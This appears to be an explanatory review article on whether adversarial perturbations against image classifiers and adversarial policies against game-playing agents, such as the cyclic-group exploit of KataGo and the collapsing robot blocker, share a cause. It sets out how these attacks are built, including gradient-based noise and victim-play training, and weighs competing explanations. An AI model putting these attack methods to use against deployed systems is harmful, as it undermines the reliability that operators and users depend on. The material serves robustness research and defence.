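# Do exploits of game-playing agents and small-perturbation attacks on classifiers have the same cause?

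## Which attacks are being compared, and what would a shared cause be?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make a trained model fail by choosing its inputs. Most research on such attacks concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted in training rather than on rules written by a person. Neural networks classify photographs, steer simulated robots and play board games, sometimes far better than people do, and researchers have found successful attacks in all three areas. These attacks look very different, and it is an open question whether they exploit one weakness of trained networks or several.

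The best-known attack on an image classifier comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern of noise that shifted each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

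Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner wins by crossing a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner never reaches it. They trained a new blocker against one particular runner. The new blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of rounds, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

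The third case is from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays well above the level of the best humans. The attacking program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring while KataGo fails to defend it, and captures it. The attacking program wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but loses to amateurs. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

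### The perturbation attack

The attack on the panda has an exact definition. A classifier with weights θ receives an image x, which is a long list of numbers, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong its output is when the correct label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adding a change d to the image:

maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

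The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the attacker's budget, the largest size allowed. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. An attack of this form is a perturbation attack. The model under attack is the victim, both here and in the games.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that many earlier methods were different ways of solving this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had solved it roughly, in a single step, by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps and pulled the image back inside the budget after each one. They also wrote the defence, adversarial training, into the same formula. An inner search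 finds the worst d for each training image, while an outer search adjusts θ to keep the loss low on the altered images.

The budget keeps the noise invisible and, if ε is small enough, ensures that the right answer stays the same. A panda with a little noise on it is still a panda. Any change of label within the budget is therefore a mistake, and nobody has to look at the picture to confirm it. In games, even a small change may change the right answer.

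### Agents, self-play and search

An agent that acts over time follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. In the cases here, a neural network computes the policy. Many agents also produce a value estimate, a prediction of how well things will go from the present situation. In Go, this is the estimated chance of winning.

The usual model of a contest between two such agents is a two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions and a reward for each player, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. For the wrestling and running robots, the state contains the positions and speeds of all the joints.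 For Go, it contains the stones on the board and any history the rules require.

The victims in both studies learned by self-play, that is, from games against current or past copies of themselves. The robots trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. KataGo's training has an extra ingredient, a tree search, which it also uses when it plays. Its network has two outputs, a policy and a value estimate, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. Starting from the position on the board, it walks down a tree of future positions, and on its own turns it takes the move c with the highest score:

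V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions already examined beyond move c, p(c) is the probability that the policy gives to c, N is the number of positions examined from the current point of the walk onwards, n(c) is the number examined beyond c, and α is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far. The right-hand term favours moves that have high probability under the policy but have been explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it assumes the reply that looks worst for the engine. Each walk ends by adding a position to the tree, and the network evaluates that position. The number of positions examined before the engine plays a move is called the number of visits, and it is the standard measure of how much computation a Go engine uses.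 When the engine reaches its visit limit, it plays one of the moves it has explored most.

During training, KataGo adjusts its network's policy to match the search result and its value estimate to predict the winner. The search improves on the network's outputs but also depends on them at every step, because the policy guides which moves the search explores and the value estimate scores the resulting positions.

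### What happens when the victim stops learning

A game against a responsive opponent seems much harder to attack than a photograph. It becomes simpler once the victim's weights are frozen, which Gleave and colleagues point out is standard practice for safety-critical systems: developers validate a model and then stop changing it. A frozen victim always draws its action a_v from the same policy π_v, so the attacker can treat it as part of the scenery. The transition function that the attacker faces is

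T_a(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

The attacker takes action a in state s, the victim acts according to its usual policy, and the game moves to its next state. The rewards change in the same way. The attacker is now the only agent making decisions, and it faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem of finding the policy that collects the largest sum of rewards, with later rewards usually discounted. It may know the rules of the game perfectly and still not know T_a, because T_a also depends on the victim's policy, which the attacker has to learn by playing.

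Rock-paper-scissors shows what this does. Suppose a victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, paper earns an average of ¼ of a point per round against this victim, rock earns 0 and scissors loses ¼. The best response is therefore to play paper every round. This strategy would lose to an opponent who noticed it and switched to scissors, but this victim doesn't adapt.

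An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one fixed agent through legal actions alone, without playing well in general. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker's tree search uses the victim's own network to predict the victim's moves, whereas an ordinary search models the opponent as reasoning like the searcher. They trained the attacker in games against the frozen victim, a method they call victim-play, and kept only the attacker's moves as training data.

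A better Go player would also beat the victim, so a win alone is not sufficient evidence of an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a circle of results like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the attacker. They also report that their attacker used about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The robot attackers needed less than 3% of their victims' training steps. A successful attacker's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win against the victim than against perfect play.

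### The Go that is needed

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones do not move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty is captured and removed from the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Tromp's *The game of Go* sets out the version of the rules that computer programs usually use. Under these rules, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones enclose.

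An eye is an empty space inside a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A stone placed in one eye while the other is still open has no liberties and captures nothing. Players call such a group alive. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go lies in recognizing early whether a group is alive or dead.

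In the attack on KataGo described on the research team's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker first places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones connect into a ring, known as a cyclic group, and the attacker then encircles the ring from outside. To save the ring, KataGo must capture some of the attacker's stones, break out or make two eyes, but it acts too late.

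Attackers have exploited two other rules, passing and superko. Wang and colleagues' earliest attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Superko prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker that leads KataGo to give away two stones in a spot where superko then blocks the recapture.

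### What each attacker may do

The three attacks differ in what the attacker can change, what it knows about the victim, and how far its inputs are from the inputs the victim normally receives.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | Access to the victim | Could the input arise in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Every pixel, each by at most ε | White-box: the weights, and so the effect of each pixel on the loss | Hardly ever; the noise is computed for the purpose |
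| Robot opponent (Gleave and colleagues) | The movements of its own body | Black-box: only the victim's actions, over unlimited games | Yes, though normal opponents stay on their feet |
| Cyclic attack in Go (Wang and colleagues) | Its own legal moves | Gray-box: the network's output for any position, but not the weights | Yes, though large rings are very rare |

Access is the least important of these columns for the question of cause. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let attackers in a simulated football game see the victim's internal activations. Those attackers did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box attackers did after 50 million. Seeing the activations sped up the search for a weakness, but the faster search is little evidence about what the weakness was. Image attacks also work without inside access. As OpenAI's *Attacking machine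 learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains, an attacker can train a substitute model, build the noise against it, and very often fool the original. An attack is said to transfer when it succeeds on a model it was not built for.

A more serious difference is the limit on what the attacker may change, but this does not always separate attacks on classifiers from attacks on game-playing agents. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, added the kind of noise used against classifiers to the screen image that a Pong-playing agent receives, and the agent missed the ball. Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, applied the idea to Go by adding two moves to a position. The moves barely altered who was winning, but they led KataGo to play badly when it had fewer than 50 visits. Wang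 and colleagues object that the altered input is unrealistic, since the move history now implies that KataGo chose a poor move a turn earlier, and that an attacker who could dictate its opponent's moves could simply make it resign. The objection is fair as a point about security, but these hybrid attacks are still useful for studying cause because they apply the image attacker's method to game-playing networks.

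Casper and colleagues separate three things people mean by "adversarial": that an attack makes the victim fail, that an observer would hardly notice it, and that it works against one particular target. They require only that the victim fails. The panda noise is also hard to notice, while a robot lying on the floor is easy to see.

Failure is harder to define in a game. For an image classifier, the perturbation budget ε determines which outputs are wrong. Tseng and colleagues note that the equivalent for a Go agent is not obvious, and they use three other standards. A robust engine should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer during play, and training an attacker that beats it should take a lot of compute. A 'small change' standard would fit Go poorly because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives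 or dies, so an engine that changes its output after one added stone may be right.

### A shared description is not yet a shared cause

All three attacks search for the worst case against a fixed model, within a defined set of actions the attacker may take. They also all fit OpenAI's broad definition of an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, which Gleave and colleagues adopt for their robots. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the KataGo work, groups the Go exploits with noisy images and with distracting sentences that derail language systems.

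But the description also fits the rock-paper-scissors player, which contains no neural network, and would fit a hand-written chess program with a bug. It covers any system in which a search for failures has succeeded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some success was certain in Go, because the game is too large for any engine to play perfectly, so every engine must have weak spots. We still need to explain why the weak spot was so easy to find and so simple that a person can use it.

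A shared cause would be a property of the networks, or of their training, whose removal would weaken both kinds of attack. It also has to be reasonably specific. "The network generalises imperfectly" is true of every mistake any network has ever made, and it predicts nothing about which mistakes go together. Five answers are specific enough to argue about:

- Over-sensitivity: the network's output shifts in response to input changes that should not matter, whether these are specks of noise or the limbs of a prone robot.
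- Thin training coverage: the victim met too few inputs of the kind the attacker uses, so nothing ever corrected its behaviour on them.
- Wrong generalisation: the network learned a rule that works in ordinary cases and misfires elsewhere, as when a test for living groups ignores the fact that a group closes into a ring (an example of over-invariance, where the output stays the same although it should change).
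- The limits of self-play: an agent that meets only opponents like itself never has to learn the answer to a strategy that none of them would try.
- Several causes: the attacks have a method in common, and each exploits a different mixture of the above.

Four tests can help to decide between them. The most direct is to look for the same internal error in both systems. Goodfellow and colleagues give a specific account of the error in an image classifier, in which many small changes add up to a large one. If an input has n numbers, and the noise moves each by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, then a weighted sum with weights of average size m shifts by εmn, which can be large when n is large even though ε is tiny. Researchers can look for the same effect in a Go network as it misjudges a ring. A match would be strong evidence of a shared cause, but it is difficult to obtain because researchers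 seldom understand a large network's calculations well enough to say which step was the mistake.

Another test is whether both failures come from the same gap in training. This claim would mean more if networks trained on more examples of the missing kind failed less, and if the improvement were similar for images and games. Showing that both inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, is not enough, because nearly every possible input is. The noisy panda is also an odd example of an off-distribution input, since it differs from a familiar photograph by less than the eye can see.

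Another test of a shared cause is whether the same remedy works against both attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks that beat it, has helped in both fields, but only partly. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect KataGo against any one fixed attack, but they could then train new attacks that beat it. The resemblance is suggestive, but training on failures helps with almost any kind of failure, so it could help against both attacks even if their causes differ. A remedy aimed at one suspected cause is more informative, especially if it helps against one attack and not the other.

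The remaining test is whether the failures respond similarly to changes in the model or in the computation it uses. The Go researchers have already applied this reasoning to Go engines. The cyclic attack beats at least half a dozen engines from different developers, and *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's site, argues that a shared property is a likelier explanation than a separate weakness in each. All of these engines used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained an engine that used a vision transformer instead, and cyclic attacks beat it too, so convolution could not be the whole explanation.

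This reasoning is hard to carry over from Go to images because some of the factors one would like to vary exist in only one of the two domains. GoogLeNet has no tree search to extend and no opponents to diversify. If self-play explained all of KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, GoogLeNet's labeling of a perturbed panda image as a gibbon would need another explanation.

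## Why do tiny changes to an image fool a classifier?

Researchers have several explanations for why faint noise can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, but they disagree about which matters most. Current networks are still vulnerable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks against a standard set of four attacks. The best network on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 75.28% when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% under attack. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, 30 networks average 46.69% when the attacker may change each value by half as much. On unaltered photographs, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are on average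 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

The five explanations below all began with images, but each also implies something about game-playing agents.

### Many small changes add up

The oldest of the five is the linear account, in which many tiny changes to the input add up to one large change in the output. Realistic numbers show how large. Networks trained on ImageNet typically receive 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these inputs, that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and that the attacker moves each input by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

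(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, as is common, a shift of 5.9 can raise a class's probability from 5% to 95%. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on noise computed to fool it.

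Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are close enough to linear for tiny changes to fool them, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. As evidence, they showed that an attack built on this assumption worked. On handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that read all ten digits had 89.4% error under attack. Training the deeper network on images with random noise added left that error at 86% to 90%, while training it on attacked images, known as adversarial training, cut it to 17.9%.

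By 2016 this explanation was "generally accepted", according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a rival. Later results contradicted its original form. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these regions exactly. Under the linear explanation, a photograph and its attacked version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The network therefore does not behave as a single linear function over the whole attack, though small effects can still add up across several regions if the slopes are similar.

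However, a shift of 5.9 is large only if ordinary scores are small. An ordinary photograph also has 150,528 inputs, and if their values line up with the weights as closely as the attacker's changes do, the ordinary score will be far larger than 5.9. So having many inputs is not enough for the attack to work. The weights must also give a lot of combined influence to inputs that contribute little to the correct answer in a normal photograph. The linear account does not explain why training would produce such weights, and most later accounts can be read as attempts to explain this.

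Its prediction about size has held up better. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used sets of images designed to isolate the effect of resolution. On one set, the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks are responsible.

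For agents, the linear account predicts that attacks on observations get easier as the observation gets larger, so a robot policy that reads a few joint positions should be harder to fool than one that reads a camera image. The account fits attacks made through legal Go moves much less well. A move changes one of 361 points by the largest possible amount, and the attacker cannot spread a faint change over the whole board. If many small effects explain KataGo's trouble with rings, they must add up inside the network, after a few large changes at the input.

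### Patterns that predict well but break easily

One reason for a network to put weight on faint details is that the details are informative. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this argument precise. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. If there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

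average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed d of y · f(x + d) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. If a barely visible texture predicts "cat" as well as the shape of the ears does, using it lowers the loss just as much.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and changed the label to match. A slightly altered photo of a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

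The new network got 63.3% of the photographs right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gives 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images.

In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be relabeled as a cat. A network that relied on the visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and do very badly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. This is strong evidence that attacks are not always meaningless noise that triggers a fault in one particular network.

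Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features this network relied on remained useful. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images, with no attacked images included, produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust. They also suggest that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. Across five network designs, those that learned best from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

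The account does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a genuinely useful feature should also support other kinds of learning, and that non-robust features fall short. The mislabelling result still stands, but it shows only that some attacks use predictive patterns.

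This account carries over to Go more easily than the linear one because it doesn't depend on many faint changes. A network trained on self-play learns whatever predicts the winner in those games. Some pattern of stones might reliably indicate that a group is safe only because no player in training had a reason to create it around an unsafe group. An attacker could then do so on purpose. Because a move in Go can change the right answer, the definition has to be changed to compare the feature with the correct assessment of the new position.

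With that change, the account predicts that KataGo misjudges a ring of stones because it uses a pattern that was reliable in its training games. Engines trained on similar games should make the same mistake.

### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

Tiny changes may also fool a classifier because of its ordinary errors, without any unusual flaw in the network. Every classifier makes some mistakes, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, even rare mistakes can lie close to almost every input.

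*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied this with an artificial task. A network has to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet a search that stayed on the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

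The reason is that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface must therefore reach almost to the equator, where most of the other points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no arrangement of errors does better than such a cap. If a classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of the order

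Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard bell curve lies. The bound applies to any model, however it was trained. On this task, the only way to push errors far away is to have fewer of them.

Real photographs do not lie evenly on a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found evidence that the bound does not carry over directly to real images. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An actual network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away, so geometry did not force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

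*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument to real photographs by counting errors on noisy copies instead of clean ones. Suppose that a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the copies wrong when random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every input. The distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is then exactly −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 inputs, lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

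Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most photographs fell near the predicted line. The nearest misclassified image was about as close to the photograph as the network's error rate on random noise would predict. The link has limits, since an adversarially trained network for MNIST resisted small attacks without improving on random noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy from about 86% to 55% on images with severely altered contrast.

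One recent explanation is that the region of input space a network assigns to each class extends in far more directions than real images of that class vary in. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A class region that extends in nearly every direction will be close to any image, including images of other classes.

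Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best had about 250. This is suggestive, but dimension and robustness are less independent measurements than they look. Each search for an image in the class region starts from fresh noise, so if the region is close to every starting point, the resulting images will vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. A high dimension may therefore partly measure how easy the network is to fool.

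In Go, the error account explains why KataGo has losing blunders somewhere near most positions. It also predicts that these blunders will become rarer as the engine gets stronger, and that an engine's error rate after random disturbances will indicate how far from a position an attacker has to go to find one. But it doesn't explain why so many of the blunders involve the same shape. A weakness that a person can learn from game records and use repeatedly looks more systematic than scattered leftover errors.

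### Robustness takes more examples

A network may also be fragile because it had enough training data to be accurate but not enough to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this can happen in a simple model. The images in one class scatter around a centre θ and those in the other around −θ. Each image has d inputs, and θ has a value for each input, typically about 1 in size. Every input also has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation σ of up to roughly d^¼.

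One labelled example is then enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker may change every input by a fixed amount ε, the number of examples that any learning method needs grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives the rate of growth, not the number of photographs needed.

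The linear account helps show where √d comes from. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of n examples, with signs adjusted for their class. Each weight then contains a random error of about σ/√n. On an ordinary image these errors mostly cancel, but the attacker matches every change to the sign of the weight, errors included, which shifts the score by roughly εσd/√n. A typical image scores about d, so the attack stops working once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ = d^¼. Here the fragile weights come from a shortage of data, not from any real pattern in the images.

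The result depends heavily on the assumed data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounded each input to +1 or −1 did not, because the rounding erased the attack. This may be why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is comparatively easy to defend. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that the number of extra examples needed depends on the distribution.

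There is some evidence that training data is also too scarce for real images. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. The best result is now 75.28%, so 47% was not the limit for CIFAR-10. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a geometric reason why adversarial training uses data inefficiently. If real images occupy a thin surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions lead off the surface, and examples placed around the known images cover the space near the surface poorly.

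A Go engine can produce as many new games as its developers can pay for, so a general shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. The shortage would have to be of particular kinds of position. If so, KataGo should improve when it trains on more rings of stones, and it should need many varied ones before an attacker can no longer find one it misjudges. Adversarial training can test this.

### Features that share directions interfere

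The most recent explanation concerns how networks store information. The activity of a network layer is a list of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that list, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

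aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary image activates only a few features at a time. But an attacker can slightly activate many features whose overlaps all shift the sum in the same direction.

Gorton and Lewis suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to encode 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the number. Adversarial training led the networks to store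 fewer features.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a multi-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but they rest on an indirect measure, and neither shows that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust.

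In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task where they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each of k classes has its own block of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer of m numbers. Attacks succeeded when m was smaller than k, and robustness fell as more classes shared the layer. When m equalled k, the network gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

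Stevinson and colleagues also varied how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations were strong enough to force nearly the same arrangement every time. They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack meant to make a classifier label a truck as a car also shifted the scores of unrelated classes such as horse and ship. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the narrow layer had two numbers to represent ten classes (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16).

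The failure of all 1,000 attacks is the most striking of these results, but the task partly guarantees it, because a network with enough room can compute the exact rule and leave no errors to find. Stevinson and colleagues also report that attacks closely matched the direction their formula predicts is optimal. This is weaker evidence, because the small network is linear and the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, agrees that the formula does not establish superposition as the source of the weakness, and notes that the image experiments measure correlations. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

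If superposition explains the cyclic attack on Go networks, a ring of stones would activate many loosely related features, which together distort the network's estimate of whether the group is alive. Researchers could test this by counting active features, as Gorton and Lewis did for ResNet18. Positions from the attack should activate more features than ordinary positions of similar complexity, and networks with wider layers should resist the attack better. But if KataGo has no feature that represents a group closing into a ring, interference cannot be corrupting that feature, and the attack must work for another reason.

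### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of the proposed explanations can be true at the same time. A photograph may contain patterns that are predictive but fragile, and a classifier will learn to use them because nothing in training discourages it. Training on a limited number of examples adds random errors to the weights, and limited room in each layer makes features overlap. With thousands of inputs, an attacker can exploit all these weaknesses at once by adding up small effects.

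Stevinson and colleagues' experiment shows that the linear account is incomplete without one of the other accounts. Their network without a bottleneck was also linear, but it had no adversarial examples because its weights matched the true rule. Small effects add up to a mistake only if the weights are wrong or rely on something the attacker can change without changing the right answer.

Researchers also disagree about where the weakness lies. Ilyas and colleagues place it in the data, because whether a feature is fragile depends on its relation to the label and on the attacker's budget. They can point to an experiment in which ordinary training on rebuilt images produced more robust networks. Stevinson and colleagues place it in the network, where the same feature may be robust or fragile depending on which other features it overlaps with. They can point to an experiment in which widening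 a layer removed the attacks while the task stayed the same. Both probably matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in a large image classifier.

The accounts also differ on whether fragile weights reflect real patterns or chance. Nakkiran's examples show that real patterns are not the whole explanation, and the mislabelling experiment shows that chance is not either, because random errors in one network's weights would not help another network recognise new photographs.

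A classifier of the spheres can become more robust only by making fewer errors. That is hard to reconcile with Bunzel's figures for photographs, where robust networks make more errors on unaltered images. Ford and colleagues avoid the conflict by counting errors on noisy images, because adversarial training does reduce those errors.

Explanations that do not depend on changes being small are more likely to account for the Go exploits too. Fragile patterns, missing examples and overlapping features could all mislead a network that faces an unusual but legal position. The linear and geometric explanations apply most naturally when an attacker can adjust many numbers slightly, as with the screen image that a Pong-playing agent receives.

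## Do tiny changes to what an agent observes work for the same reasons?

An attacker can also add the kind of noise used against image classifiers to an agent's observations. This changes only the system under attack, which now learns by reinforcement learning and acts many times in a row. If the noise fools agents for the same reasons it fools classifiers, the two kinds of system share at least one weakness.

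*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, the 2017 study with the Pong agent that missed the ball, covered four Atari games and three training algorithms. Each agent read the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues used Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, which needs a correct label. Moments in a game have no such label, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and altered the input to make the network less likely to choose it.

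In many cases, changing each pixel's value by 0.001, a change too small to store in an 8-bit image, cut the agent's score by half or more. Agents trained by all three algorithms were vulnerable, but those trained by deep Q-learning were the easiest to fool. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

Noise computed on one agent also harmed other agents trained separately on the same game, though less than noise computed on the victim itself, and less still if the training algorithm differed. Agents that start from different random weights learn from different data, because an agent's early choices determine what it sees later in training. The attacks therefore exploit something that separate training runs have in common despite this difference, as they do in classifiers.

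### What a sequence of decisions adds

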